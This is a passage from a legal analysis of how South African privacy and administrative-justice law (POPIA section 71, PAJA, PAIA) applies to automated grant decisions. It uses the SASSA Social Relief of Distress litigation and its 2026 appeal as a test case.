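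The Regulator can also grant exemptions under section 37, where the public interest or a clear benefit to someone substantially outweighs the interference with privacy. The public interest includes "important economic and financial interests of a public body", so an agency trying to save money on wrongly paid grants could apply. But an exemption only permits breaches of a "condition" for processing in chapter 3 of POPIA, such as accuracy or openness, or of a measure that gives effect to one. Section 71 is in chapter 8, so on this wording an exemption wouldn't lift its prohibition. It may still weaken the remedy, because section 99 makes an exemption a defence to claims for damages, which can include claims for breaches of section 71.

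Section 38 is narrower. It covers functions of public bodies, and functions the law gives to others, that aim to protect the public from dishonesty or malpractice in financial services, company management or the professions. A body that disciplines doctors could use it to avoid giving notice under section 18 if notice would prejudice its work. A grant agency checking its applicants could not, because it is not assessing them as financiers or professionals. Section 38 also provides no exemption from section 71.

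Section 11(3) lets people object on reasonable grounds to processing that a public body carries out under a public law duty, unless legislation provides for that processing. The body must then stop. This is of little use to a grant applicant, because the agency would also stop processing her application.

### Enforcement and guidance

A breach of section 71 is an "interference" with the protection of personal information, which gives the Regulator power to act. Anyone can ask it to assess whether particular processing complies with POPIA. The Regulator can serve an information notice that compels the agency to report on its processing, and it could use this power to obtain the clerk's logs. It can also issue an enforcement notice ordering the agency to stop the processing, and the agency has 30 days to appeal to the High Court. An agency that ignores an enforcement notice commits an offence,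 although a breach of section 71 is not an offence in itself.

A data subject can also sue for damages, or ask the Regulator to sue on her behalf, without having to prove that the agency acted intentionally or negligently. The agency may defend itself by showing that compliance was not reasonably practicable. This could be a serious defence for an agency that processes a very large number of applications each month, although a court might answer that the agency chose a system it could not run lawfully.

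The Regulator had issued little guidance on section 71 under these powers by the time the South African commentators wrote. Alkalay, writing after SCHUFA, found no regulations, opinions or guidelines from the Regulator on what counts as a legal consequence or a substantial effect. Leipsig found in 2024 that no code of conduct approved or published by the Regulator explained what "appropriate measures" should mean for decisions under a law or code. Public bodies depend on those measures to make solely automated decisions based on profiles.

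## Reasons and fair procedure when a public body decides

An applicant wrongly denied a grant because of a payroll match probably gets no help from section 71 of POPIA, but she can still turn to administrative law. The *Promotion of Administrative Justice Act, 2000* (PAJA) covers a public body's decision whether or not a person took part in it, so an agency can't avoid the Act by adding or removing a clerk. But PAJA applies only if the agency has taken "administrative action".

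### When a software output is administrative action

Under PAJA, administrative action is a decision, or a failure to take one, that adversely affects somebody's rights and has a direct, external legal effect. It must come from an organ of state using a public power, or from a private person or company doing so under an "empowering provision". The definition excludes some acts of government, including law-making, court judgments and decisions to prosecute. Refusing a grant clearly falls within the definition, because PAJA's list of decisions includes refusing to make an award.

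It is less certain whether a fixed rule running on a computer makes a "decision", because of the Supreme Court of Appeal's judgment in *Nedbank Ltd v Mendelow NO and Another* (2013). A man had forged his mother's signature on a deed of sale for her property and his brother's on a consent to the sale. Relying on the consent, an official called the Master of the High Court signed a certificate, and the Registrar of Deeds then registered the transfer. The court held that these acts were purely clerical and fell outside PAJA, because a decision "must entail some form of choice or evaluation".

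Under *Mendelow*, whether a decision is clerical depends on what the law requires the official to do. An agency could argue that its payroll match is clerical because the software automatically refuses anyone whose identity number is on the list, but a law that tells the agency to support people who cannot support themselves requires it to weigh evidence about their means. If the agency replaces that assessment with a database lookup, it has used an evaluative power mechanically. That may be a ground for challenging the refusal, and it is a poor reason to exempt the refusal from review. The court's remarks about clerical acts were also unnecessary to the result, because the mother's estate had already won on the ground that a forged sale does not transfer ownership.

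If a court nevertheless accepted that the match involved no decision, the agency would have failed to decide the application at all, and PAJA lets a court review that failure too. The argument that the match is merely clerical is strongest where legislation makes the database result conclusive, because the agency then has nothing left to evaluate. The applicant would have to challenge the legislation itself, as campaigners did with the grant regulations that a High Court declared invalid in January 2025. The government's appeal was still awaiting a hearing in August 2026, according to The Conversation's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

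When officials at the Department of Home Affairs suspected that someone was an illegal immigrant, they placed a marker against that person's identity number, and the computer system automatically blocked the ID. People found out when a bank, a clinic or a grant office turned them away. In *P.P.M and Others v Minister of Home Affairs and Others* (2024), the department told the High Court that it had recently unblocked more than 1.8 million IDs, and more than 700,000 remained blocked at the time of the hearing.

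The department did not dispute that PAJA applied, so the judgment is weak authority on whether software can make a decision. It is more useful as guidance on system design. The High Court had no objection to a marker that only flags an ID number for investigation, but no law authorised the department to block an ID on suspicion alone. The court found the practice unlawful even though the department's counsel explained that the system could not place a marker first and block the ID later.

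A fraud score probably has no direct, external legal effect if it only refers a case to an investigator, but it does if it automatically stops a payment. PAJA's list of decisions includes suspending an award.

Under PAJA, the decision-maker is the "administrator", which must be an organ of state or a natural or juristic person. Software is none of these, so the agency is the administrator even if no employee saw the file. A vendor is normally only a supplier, but a company that ran the whole assessment for the agency might itself be an administrator. This is because an empowering provision can be an agreement and, as the Supreme Court of Appeal repeated in *Mendelow*, the nature of the power matters most, not who exercises it.

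### Notice and a chance to respond

Section 3 of PAJA applies when a public body's decision would materially and adversely affect a person's rights or legitimate expectations. Before deciding, the body must give the person adequate notice of what it proposes and a reasonable opportunity to make representations. It must also state its decision clearly and tell the person about any right of review or appeal and the right to ask for reasons. It may, at its discretion, let the person bring a lawyer, dispute the information against them or appear in person.

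Suppose the income limit is R600 a month, and the woman whose brother sent her money for school shoes received R750 in her account, R400 from washing clothes and R350 from him. Proper notice would tell her that the agency had found R750 and proposed to refuse her application, and would give her a week or two to reply. She would send her brother's message about the shoes. A system that declines her within seconds of querying the bank leaves no time for notice or a reply.

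The agency could fairly argue that the application form was her opportunity to make representations about facts she supplied herself. But she couldn't use the form to comment on deposits that the software found elsewhere, because she didn't know the agency would use them as evidence.

The agency has a better argument under section 3(4), which allows a departure from these steps where that is reasonable and justifiable. The relevant factors include urgency and the need for efficient administration, and an agency with millions of applicants can plausibly rely on both. Software can send the notices, but somebody has to read the replies. However, the likely effect of the decision is also a factor, and it weighs heavily against skipping the step when the applicant may be left without money for food. The agency could also greatly reduce the work by inviting replies only from people whom a single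 deposit or database entry would exclude.

Home Affairs blocked people's IDs without first giving them notice, a hearing or written reasons. The first applicant in the case, called Ms M in the judgment, had been a permanent resident since 1998. She reported suspected identity theft to the department in 2012, and officials found a second identity number linked to her name. In October 2020, the department wrote that her fingerprints matched those on record and that the markers would stay. The court ordered the department to stop blocking IDs without a fair procedure, which the Mail & Guardian summarised as written notice of the problem, reasonable time to respond and a proper investigation.

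### Written reasons and the presumption against silence

Section 5 of PAJA gives a person 90 days to request written reasons, counted from when she learned of the decision or reasonably should have. The agency then has 90 days to provide them. If it takes all 90 days to explain why it refused or stopped a monthly grant, she will have gone three months without the money before she learns why. A court can shorten the agency's time in the interests of justice, but a court application costs far more than the grant.

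Section 5(6) of PAJA already provides a way around this delay. An agency can ask the Minister of Justice to publish a list of decisions for which it will give reasons without being asked, and the minister must publish the list within 14 days. An agency whose software holds the figures behind every refusal could make this request without any new AI law.

If an agency fails to give adequate reasons for a decision, a court reviewing the decision must presume that the agency had no good reason for it, unless the agency proves otherwise. The presumption does not apply if it was reasonable and justifiable to withhold reasons and the agency immediately told the person that it was doing so. Because the presumption applies only in court, an agency runs little risk when it ignores requests from people who cannot afford to litigate.

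The Supreme Court of Appeal's *City of Johannesburg Metropolitan Municipality v San Ridge Heights Rental Property* (2023) shows how much a person can gain from the presumption. The city classified a complex of 470 flats as a "multi dwelling" and charged the owner R416.47 per unit per month for sewerage. The owner thought the R250 tariff for blocks of flats should apply, but the city ignored the owner's letters and appeal. In court, the city argued that the classification was self-explanatory because its tariff policy defined the categories. The judges replied that the policy only defined them and that the city had not explained what it considered when it put this property in this category, a failure to give reasons that they called "fatal".

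The same answer would meet an agency that refused a grant and pointed to the published regulations. But the owner in *San Ridge* did not get the lower tariff. The judges lacked the property valuations they would have needed to choose a category themselves, so they sent the matter back to the city to decide again. That was in July 2023, four years after the disputed tariff took effect. (The judgment also describes the presumption as covering bad faith, but section 5(3) refers only to the absence of good reason.)

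### What courts require of adequate reasons

PAJA doesn't define "adequate". In *Phambili Fisheries* (2003), the Supreme Court of Appeal adopted a test from an Australian judgment, under which the person affected should be able to say, in effect, "I now understand why the decision went against me", and judge whether it is worth challenging. To make this possible, the decision-maker must set out:

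- its understanding of the relevant law
- the findings of fact on which its conclusions depend, especially any that are in dispute
- the reasoning that led from these to the conclusion

The statement of reasons must use clear language and avoid vague generalities or the formal wording of statutes. Its length depends on the importance and complexity of the decision and the time available, and a page or two is often enough.

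The dispute was about fishing quotas. A senior official had deducted 5% from each company's allocation for the previous year and redistributed it according to scores for factors such as racial transformation and investment. The companies complained that he had not explained why he chose 5%. The court thought that question had no answer, because an official with discretion must at some point simply pick a number, as a judge does when fixing damages.

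An agency could reasonably cite this passage to defend not explaining why a scoring system's cut-off is 40 rather than 41. But the official in *Phambili* had shown that he was weighing faster transformation against the stability of the industry. An agency that left the cut-off at the vendor's default has made no such choice. Nor can an agency use the ruling to justify not telling an applicant how she came to score 31.

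*Koyabe* (2009), a Constitutional Court judgment, requires less of officials. Home Affairs had withdrawn several people's permanent residence. It told them by letter that an investigation had found they obtained identity documents by fraud, and it named the sections of the Immigration Act that made them prohibited persons as a result. The department argued that it only had to give them a prescribed form. The court rejected this as over-formalistic but found the letters adequate. Reasons need not be minutely detailed or show how every fact was weighed, and even the "briefest pro forma reasons" may be enough if they are intelligible and informative in context. Reasons are ordinarily adequate if they let the person make out a reasonably substantial case for a review or an appeal. The test is objective, so it isn't enough that the agency considered its own letter clear.

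Standard wording generated by a computer is therefore acceptable in principle. But the letters in *Koyabe* were sufficient partly because an immigration officer had already met the people concerned to discuss the fraud allegations. Someone who applied on a phone and heard nothing until the refusal has no such background, so her notice has to contain more.

### Three refusal notices

Suppose the agency sends the woman with R750 in her account one of three notices. The first is "Application declined." This is a clear statement of the decision, which section 3 requires, but it contains no reasons. She can only guess whether the agency objected to her income, her age or a misspelt surname.

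The second is "Alternative income identified." It gives the ground of refusal and implies a rule about income, and the agency could argue that it is no shorter than *Koyabe* allows. But the people in that case knew which fact the department held against them. This woman doesn't know which deposit the agency counted, how much it was or which month it fell in. She may not think of her brother's money as income, so she could simply reply that she has no other income, which is hardly a substantial case for an appeal. A court might accept the notice for someone whose account showed a single large salary payment, because that person would know what it meant. It is probably inadequate for most applicants. The agency also couldn't avoid the presumption in section 5(3) just by giving her some reasons, because the presumption depends on whether they were adequate.

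The third notice reads:

> We refused your application for June because your income was above the limit of R600 a month in the grant regulations. Your bank reported deposits of R400 on 4 June and R350 on 18 June, which total R750. We count all deposits as income.

This notice satisfies *Phambili* in four lines because it gives the rule, the facts and the calculation. She can see that the R350 was a gift, and that she has a legal argument, because the regulations may not allow the agency to treat every deposit as income. Reasons can be adequate without justifying the decision, and these would make the refusal much easier to overturn. The notice would not be difficult to produce, since the software had to retrieve the two deposits and add them up to refuse her.

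### Reasons and the logic of a system

When software applies a fixed rule, an agency can nearly give the reasons for a decision by explaining how the system works and adding the applicant's own figures. When the software is a statistical model, an explanation of how it works no longer gives the reasons for a particular decision. Novazi similarly distinguishes between explaining a system's functionality and explaining the rationale for a specific decision.

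Suppose an agency uses a model to predict applicants' reliability, and a clerk refuses a man after seeing his score. The agency tells him, accurately and clearly, that the model compares 14 facts about each applicant with the records of past applicants, gives most weight to changes of address and gaps in employment, and recommends refusal below a score of 40. This explains how the model works but doesn't give him reasons for his refusal. He still doesn't know his score, which of his 14 facts lowered it, or why the agency believes that someone who scores 39 does not qualify.

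Suppose instead that the agency writes that the rules require proof of residence, that he gave three addresses in a year, and that he sent no proof for the current one. Those are reasons, and he can respond with a lease or a letter from his landlord. But he learns nothing about the model, and might not even learn that there was one, so he cannot tell whether it gives lower scores to everyone who moves often, as seasonal farm workers do.

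Worse, the clerk may have refused him because of the score and picked the missing proof of residence afterwards as a respectable explanation. The letter would still look adequate. A court can set aside a decision that has no rational connection to the reasons given for it, but this refusal would be rationally connected to the invented reason. To expose it, he would need evidence from the agency's own records that it routinely approved people with high scores who had also sent no proof of residence.

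Section 71 of POPIA requires information about the "underlying logic" in some cases, while PAJA requires reasons. An agency that complies with one duty can easily breach the other. Giving the score itself as the reason is also not enough under PAJA. "You scored 31" has the same defect as Johannesburg's definition of a multi dwelling, because it assigns the person to a category without explaining why.

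### Grounds for challenging a decision

A court can review administrative action only on the grounds in section 6 of PAJA. Several of these grounds suit automated decisions, though Parliament did not write any of them with software in mind.

One ground for reviewing a decision is that the administrator acted under a delegation of power that the law did not authorise. A computer can't hold a delegated power in the ordinary sense, so the complaint will usually be that the official who holds the power has abandoned it to the software. Courts allow officials a good deal of help. In *The Minister of Environmental Affairs and Tourism v Scenematic Fourteen (Pty) Ltd* (2005), a fishing case, the Supreme Court of Appeal held that the procedure used by the minister's delegate did not stop him from exercising his discretion or amount to an abdication of his power.

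The official in *Phambili* also worked from scores that others had prepared, but he dropped the scores for by-catch and offal because the underlying figures were not reliable enough. A clerk who confirms 400 recommendations a day could not do the same. If the agency's instructions forbid her to depart from the score, an applicant might also argue that she acted on the "unauthorised or unwarranted dictates of another person or body", which is a separate ground of review.

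A court can also intervene if the agency took irrelevant considerations into account or ignored relevant ones. Counting a gift as income could well qualify if the law makes only income relevant. Relying on an outdated payroll entry could well qualify too. PAJA has a ground for errors of law but no separate one for errors of fact, so the applicant would have to present the entry as an irrelevant consideration.

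Section 6 also does not list rigid application of a rule by name. The complaint that an official with a discretion applied a policy as if it allowed no exceptions fits most naturally under the failure to consider something relevant. Software is very exposed to this complaint because a fixed rule uses only the factors its programmers included. But the complaint applies only where there is a discretion. If valid regulations exclude everyone with deposits above R600, an agency that refuses the woman with R750 is applying the law.

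Irrationality may be the most promising ground for challenging a bad formula. A decision must be rationally connected to its purpose, to the purpose of the law that authorises it, to the information before the administrator and to the reasons given. In *Foodcorp (Pty) Ltd v Deputy Director General* (2004), the Supreme Court of Appeal set aside allocations of pilchard and anchovy rights because the formula behind them produced irrational results. This is the closest South African precedent for reviewing the output of a calculation. A formula can be irrational even if it was applied consistently to everyone. But *Phambili* shows that a crude formula can survive review if the official can explain its purpose.

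Before going to court on any of these grounds, a person must normally use any internal appeal the law provides, and then start proceedings within 180 days. Courts can waive the appeal requirement in exceptional circumstances. In *Koyabe*, the Constitutional Court said courts should consider whether the internal remedy is available, effective and adequate. An appeal in which the same software rechecks the same bank data would probably not meet those criteria. If the person wins in court, the court will usually set the refusal aside and return the application to the agency, which can still refuse it on better grounds.

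### Access to records under PAIA

PAJA entitles only people affected by a decision to reasons, but a journalist or researcher who has never applied for a grant can use PAIA to request an agency's records. Useful records would include the income rule's specification, the list of databases the software checks, the instructions to clerks, the vendor's contract and any tests of how often the system is wrong. The man who suspects that the missing proof of residence was a pretext could ask for statistics on applications approved without it, with personal details removed.

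He would get them only if the agency had compiled them, because PAIA covers only records that exist.

Section 36 of PAIA also requires a public body to refuse access to a third party's trade secrets, and to other commercial or technical information whose disclosure would probably harm that party's commercial or financial interests. The body may disclose this information if the third party consents. A vendor will naturally call its model's weights a trade secret, but its claim is much weaker for the cut-off the agency chose or the number of applicants the agency refused last year.

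Section 42 of PAIA allows, but does not require, a public body to refuse access to a computer program owned by the state. An agency that wrote its own eligibility software could therefore publish the code, while one that bought its software may have to keep the vendor's secrets. The exemption covers the program and doesn't automatically extend to a policy document that explains the program's rules in plain language, which would be more useful to most applicants than the code.

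Section 46 overrides these protections if the public interest in disclosure clearly outweighs the harm and the record would reveal a substantial breach of the law or an imminent and serious risk to public safety or the environment. This test is hard to meet for someone who wants the record to find out whether the agency is breaking the law.

Section 5 of PAJA contains no exception for trade secrets. An agency could argue that trade secrets justify withholding reasons, but it would have to show that this was reasonable in the circumstances, which would probably be hard when it has refused someone a grant. A vendor's confidentiality clause may allow the agency to leave the model's weights out of a PAIA response, but the agency still has a duty to explain why it refused the applicant.

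A refused applicant who understands why she lost should lodge her appeal in time and ask for the records while it is pending. The applicants in *Koyabe* had three days to request a review by the minister. Instead, they sent Home Affairs extensive PAIA requests for its investigation files and argued that they could not seek the review without more information. The Constitutional Court held that the letters they had received told them enough and that their court case was premature.

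## The Social Relief of Distress grant as a test case

The Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant pays R370 a month to about 8 million poor adults of working age. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and has repeatedly extended it. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) administers the grant and uses software to decide who gets it. In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria declared the software's main checks invalid, but the court relied on the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance and did not consider section 71 of POPIA. The case is therefore more useful for understanding how automated refusals go wrong than for establishing what the law requires of automated decisions in general.

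### How SASSA assesses an application

The process comes from the Minister of Social Development's *Regulations Relating to COVID-19 Social Relief of Distress, 2022* (2022), which ministers have since amended several times. It works as follows:

1. The applicant fills in an online form, gives her bank details and declares that she has insufficient means. The regulations treat her application as consent for SASSA to share her information with Home Affairs, banks and any other institution it considers necessary.
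2. Software looks up her identity number in government databases, including those of Home Affairs, the tax authority, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. An entry may count as a sign of income.
3. Software checks with her bank how much money came in that month. If the total is above R624, she does not qualify.
4. SASSA must decide by the end of the month on applications it received before the 15th. It sends the result electronically, and a refusal must include reasons and mention the right to appeal.
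5. She has 90 days to appeal online to an Independent Tribunal, which has another 90 days to decide. She may not submit any evidence or information that she did not give SASSA when she applied.

High Court judge Twala (2025) described the bank check as "fully automated" in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. SASSA repeats the check every month to see who still qualifies, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. With about 15 million people on the system, that could mean up to 180 million automated assessments a year.

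Suppose an applicant named Nomsa earns R400 a month braiding hair, and her customers pay by bank transfer. In June, her aunt also sends her R300 for the bus fare to a funeral. Her deposits come to R700, which is R76 over the limit, so the software rejects her application. If it had counted only her regular earnings, she would have been R224 under the limit and received the grant.

Nomsa would want to explain on appeal that the R300 was a gift, but the rule against new information prevents this unless she mentioned the gift when she applied. The regulations used to provide for a screening questionnaire on how much applicants had received in the past month, including gifts. The minister removed that provision in April 2025. The tribunal has to reassess the refusal using the information it already has, a deposit total of R700. If it takes the full 90 days, she will find out around the end of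 September that she has lost R370 for June.

Twala rejected the practice of counting every deposit. Under the court's order, "income" means money received regularly from employment, business or investments. "Financial support" means other money that the applicant receives regularly, benefits from and has a legal right to receive. The table compares the results, assuming that SASSA adds income and financial support together.

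| Money received in the month | Total-deposits rule | High Court's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| R400 in earnings and a one-off R300 gift | Refused | Approved, because only R400 counts |
| R400 in earnings and R300 that an aunt sends every month | Refused | Approved, because the aunt has no legal duty to pay |
| R400 in earnings and R300 in monthly maintenance from a former husband | Refused | Refused, because all R700 counts |
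| R400 in earnings in one account and a R300 gift in another | Approved | Approved |
| R900 in regular earnings, all in cash | Approved | Refused, if SASSA finds out |

The regulations apply the total-deposits rule to each account separately, so Nomsa would, oddly, have qualified if her aunt had paid the bus fare into a second account. The High Court's definitions are better at identifying who is poor, but they are harder to automate because a monthly total doesn't show who sent the money, why, or whether they will send it again.

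### The evidence of wrongful refusals

The Institute for Economic Justice, an economic policy think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities to claim social security, started the case in July 2023. The institute says they filed affidavits from 79 grant applicants. Some applicants described being refused because of a government database entry that SASSA had not checked, and Twala treated this evidence as uncontested.

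Affidavits can show that wrongful refusals happen, but not how often. The applicants' main estimate came from an October 2021 report, which the judgment attributes to the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit and a National Treasury team. Officials had told the researchers that the unemployment data was one to two years old. Because South Africans move in and out of work so often, the researchers inferred from the data's age that the system was falsely rejecting about 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. They did not base the estimate on an audit of refused cases, and it predates the 2022 regulations. Twala recorded it as part of the applicants' argument without adopting it. Treasury would still find it awkward to dismiss the report, because its own staff apparently helped to write it.

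The Institute for Economic Justice also surveyed 900 people who had gone without the grant and found that 89.7% of exclusions in an average month were wrong, or 76% by another count from the same survey. Neither figure measures the software's error rate, because the survey covered only poor people who had missed out, including some who never applied and some whom SASSA approved but did not pay. The institute also found that 80% of rejections came from misclassifying people's finances. This finding is more useful because it shows that the means checks were the main source of the problem.

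The government estimated that about 18.3 million people of eligible age had incomes below the limit. In March 2023, about 14 million applied and SASSA approved 8.3 million. At least 4 million eligible people therefore did not apply that month, and a more accurate bank check would not help them.

### Government's defence

Treasury joined the case to defend the regulations, and parts of its argument were strong. A programme that pays public money to millions of people needs a way to check who qualifies. Treasury said that no other method showed an individual's income as reliably as bank data, and that without it SASSA would end up paying everyone, including people who did not need the money. Online applications were quick, while in-person applications would be slower and would require spending money to equip offices. The state was already spending about R250 billion a year on social grants,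 and in 2024/25 it spent R321.6 billion more in total than it collected in revenue.

Treasury also warned that excluding gifts and loans from income could cost up to R60 billion a year. The judgment is inconsistent about whether this was the extra cost or the new total. At R370 a month, R60 billion would fund grants for about 13.5 million people. That is plausible as a total, but adding 13.5 million people to the roughly 8 million who already received the grant would exceed the 18.3 million people government thought were below the limit.

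The argument about fraud is harder to assess. GroundUp's *Most social grant fraud involves officials, not beneficiaries, report says* describes an analysis of reported cases between 2014 and 2025, about 75% of which involved officials, employees or contractors. This suggests government has concentrated too much on applicants. However, the analysis came from the Institute for Economic Justice, which is a party to the case, and reported cases don't include fraud that the checks deterred.

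Treasury's weakest argument was that appeals would correct mistaken refusals. The government's lawyers conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow because it did not allow new evidence.

### The High Court's findings and orders

Twala agreed with Treasury that a programme of this size carried a serious risk of abuse and needed safeguards, but found these particular safeguards unreasonable.

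The online-only rule excluded people without smartphones, computer skills or a reliable network, although applicants for other grants could get help at a SASSA office. Government had suggested that people in rural areas could borrow a phone from a friend, a relative or their chief, but Twala called the chief's phone "irrelevant".

Both sides accepted that the information used in the database checks was unreliable because government did not update it regularly. Twala thought it absurd to expect grant applicants to correct government's own records.

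The bank check measures how much money arrived but can't distinguish wages from a gift, a loan or cash that the applicant is holding for someone else. Some families also share an account. SASSA had called the check a blunt instrument in its reports. Twala found that the check was unfair and unreasonable, and that it breached sections 9 and 27 of the Constitution.

Twala also found that government was using the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. This finding may be the most vulnerable on appeal. Treasury denied this motive, and the judge seems to have inferred it mainly from a budget that covered only 10.5 million people and from government's continued use of checks it knew were faulty. The findings about accuracy can stand without it, because a check that treats money for a bus fare as income is unreasonable whatever its designers intended.

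Although the campaigners won on other points, Twala saw nothing wrong with the form's questions about gifts and other support, because SASSA could ask about all of an applicant's money and then count only the relevant part.

The main orders were to:

- allow people to apply at SASSA offices as well as online
- adopt the new definitions of income and financial support
- declare the database and bank checks invalid
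- delete the word "not" from the rule on appeal evidence, so that people may submit new information
- declare invalid the R624 limit, the R370 amount and the rule that capped payments at the year's budget
- require plans within four months to raise the grant and the limit, and to fix the failure to pay 10% to 15% of approved applicants each month

The order on the bank check was broader than necessary. The applicants had suggested, as an alternative, that SASSA disregard bank results only until it fixed specific defects, such as counting money twice when it moved between household members. Twala instead struck out both checks, which left SASSA with little more than grant applicants' own answers as evidence of their means. The government could design a better check, but the judgment gives it little guidance on what would be acceptable.

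### The appeal of August 2026

On 18 March 2025, Twala gave government leave to appeal against the whole judgment, citing the complexity of the case and the number of people it affected. The old rules have continued to apply in the meantime. Legal Academy's *Social Relief of Distress Grant* (2026) notes that the regulations of 2 April 2026 extended the grant without changing the qualifying criteria.

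The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp, Herman van Eeden, for SASSA and the Department of Social Development, argued that replacing the automated process with one that needed human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". Judge Pieter Meyer asked why people who couldn't afford a cellphone could not get help at a SASSA office. Van Eeden said that offices now had self-help kiosks, but Jason Brickhill, for the campaigners, replied that SASSA had only piloted them at some offices.

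Brickhill also argued that the online system could continue, with in-person applications as an extra option for a minority of new applicants. This is a good answer about the form, but it doesn't explain how SASSA would verify 15 million people's means without the bank check. Treasury's estimate of the cost of the campaigners' case doesn't help much either. GroundUp reported it as R93 billion to R139 billion, while *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reported it as R93 billion to R109 billion. According to GroundUp, the estimate depended on how far the grant and the income limit rose, so it isn't the cost of a more accurate check.

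According to Roberts, Brickhill told the judges that database errors "may be as high as 33%", citing only "some of the sources". The figure is close to the 2021 estimate of 35%, but Brickhill described it as the share of applicants wrongly excluded, while the 2021 estimate was a share of eligible people. If SASSA wrongly refused 33% of 15 million applicants, or about 5 million people, roughly three-quarters of its refusals would be wrong, since it approves about 8.5 million. That may be true, but an estimate based on the age of the unemployment data in 2021 is not enough to establish it.

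Brickhill's other claim, that 99% of a million monthly appeals fail, has a firmer basis. The Citizen reported that the authorities had approved roughly 112,000 of about 10 million appeals in the previous financial year, presumably 2023/24, since the George Herald (2024) carried the same report that September. Officials rounded the success rate to 2%, but these numbers give 1.1%. A million a month is slightly higher than the annual figure implies, though official counts from the People's Assembly show more than a million appeals for each of April and May 2022. The tribunal counts appeals by the month of the refusal, so one person can account for several.

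The tribunal reverses about one in 90 of the refusals appealed to it. If a tenth of all refusals were wrong, and the people affected appealed as often as everyone else, a working appeal system would reverse about one in ten. Either wrongful refusals are much rarer than the campaigners believe, or the tribunal isn't finding them. The department's director of appeals, John Mokoele, attributed the exclusions to better data validation. However, the tribunal probably is missing wrongful refusals, because it mostly rechecks the data that led to them. Van Eeden said that refused applicants could correct their details on the relevant database, after which the tribunal would verify the new information. This might help someone with an old entry on the student aid database, but it wouldn't help Nomsa, because her bank record is accurate and SASSA misinterprets it.

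The Global Center on AI Governance took part as a friend of the court, an outside body that assists the judges with argument. The Centre for Applied Legal Studies at the University of the Witwatersrand represented it. Gaertner sets out the Global Center's position in *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants*: algorithms without transparency and other safeguards can exclude or discriminate against people living in poverty, and cases from other countries confirm this. The Global Center's counsel, Letlhogonolo Mokgoroane, told the judges that an automated decision about survival support requires "individualised, intelligible reasons" and that a bare online rejection falls short of the constitutional minimum.

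Mokgoroane also argued that if automated processing "in truth" determines someone's access to credit or a benefit, the decision remains open to legal scrutiny. The CJEU reasoned similarly about credit scores in SCHUFA. Neither Roberts nor GroundUp reports any argument about section 71 itself.

Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. Social development officials are waiting for the judgment before finalising a policy on permanent income support, and government has extended the grant to March 2028. The ruling could also affect other grants. According to a statement from the Parliament of South Africa, new Treasury conditions require SASSA to verify incomes against the same kinds of database across the grant system, and Treasury may withhold funding if SASSA does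 not comply. The Institute for Economic Justice objects in *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) that children, older people and people with disabilities now face checks that the High Court has already found unlawful.

### What the High Court decided about automation

The judgment's reasoning doesn't support reading it as a ruling against automated decisions, although Twala mentioned that the bank check was fully automated in the same sentence that called it unfair. The check was unlawful because it counted the wrong money. A clerk adding up Nomsa's deposits would have made the same mistake, and software that could recognise her aunt's R300 as a gift would have avoided it. Mark Gaffley, of the Global Center on AI Governance, wrote in The Conversation that automated decision processes are "not inherently unlawful" but need monitoring. This is closer to the judgment than the advice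 in the article's headline that governments should not rely on AI for grant decisions at all.

The High Court did not decide what SASSA has to explain to a refused applicant. The regulations already required reasons for every refusal, and the campaigners challenged neither that rule nor the wording of the notices. PAJA appears in the judgment only in an argument about the court's power to grant remedies, and POPIA does not appear. Mokgoroane's argument about reasons was not part of the original challenge, so the Supreme Court of Appeal could uphold every order without deciding whether a one-line rejection is adequate.

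### Whether section 71 covers the grant check

Refusing someone a grant is serious enough to fall under section 71's ban on solely automated decisions based on a profile. The decision also appears to be solely automated, and van Eeden comes close to conceding this when warning about human intervention. The main dispute would be over whether the check creates a profile.

The best argument that it does comes from the regulations, which call the checks a "proxy means test" and refer to databases that "may indicate" income. A proxy is an indirect measure. SASSA looks up Nomsa's deposits because it treats the total as a sign of whether she can support herself, not because the law disqualifies anyone who receives R700. Using the total this way fits the GDPR's definition of profiling.

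SASSA could argue that it only verifies eligibility, since its software compares one total with one limit. The register it must keep under the regulations covers applicants' identities, the dates of applications and decisions, and payments, but no assessment of the person. This argument would probably succeed for a single database match, but the wording of the regulations makes a court slightly more likely to find that the combined means test involves a profile.

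If SASSA used software to apply the High Court's definition of income, the software would almost certainly create a profile. To work out whether the R300 was regular, it would need several months of Nomsa's transactions and the names of the people who paid her. It would then assess a pattern over time, like the system in Alkalay's example that bases a driver's fine on past conduct. A more accurate check would therefore intrude further into her private life, and SASSA would find it harder to argue that section 71 did not apply.

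Nomsa has no contract with SASSA, so the agency could rely only on the exception for decisions governed by a law that specifies appropriate measures to protect her. The regulations contain a few measures that might qualify.

The most useful protection is the duty to give reasons, which was still in the version of the law on acts.co.za in June 2026. But it doesn't expressly require SASSA to say that software made the decision or which deposits it counted. The right to appeal is much weaker than it looks. The Citizen reported that the online appeal form makes people choose their reason from a list, so Nomsa may have nowhere to mention the gift. For contracts, section 71(3) requires an opportunity to make representations, and she hardly has one if she can't mention it.

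The regulations also require SASSA to process personal information in accordance with POPIA. This requirement adds no safeguard, because POPIA leaves the measures for the regulations to specify. The deemed consent does not exempt SASSA from section 71, which has no exception for consent.

The current regulations therefore probably fail to specify appropriate measures, and the government would struggle to argue otherwise after conceding that the appeal process is too narrow. If the Supreme Court of Appeal upholds the order allowing new evidence, the court will fix the worst defect without having to mention POPIA. SASSA would still need to give reasons specific enough to show Nomsa that the R300 was the problem, and an appeal that can take 90 days would remain a poor remedy for someone who needs the money this month.

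A breach of section 71 would affect approvals as well as refusals. Approvals also have legal consequences, and the exception for decisions under a law, unlike the one for contracts, has no special rule for people who got what they asked for. On a literal reading, SASSA would be acting unlawfully each time its software approved one of the 8 million people who receive the grant. A court would be very reluctant to stop those payments. It can make any just and equitable order in a constitutional case, so it would more likely give the minister a deadline to add the missing safeguards while the payments continued.

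## What counts as an explanation

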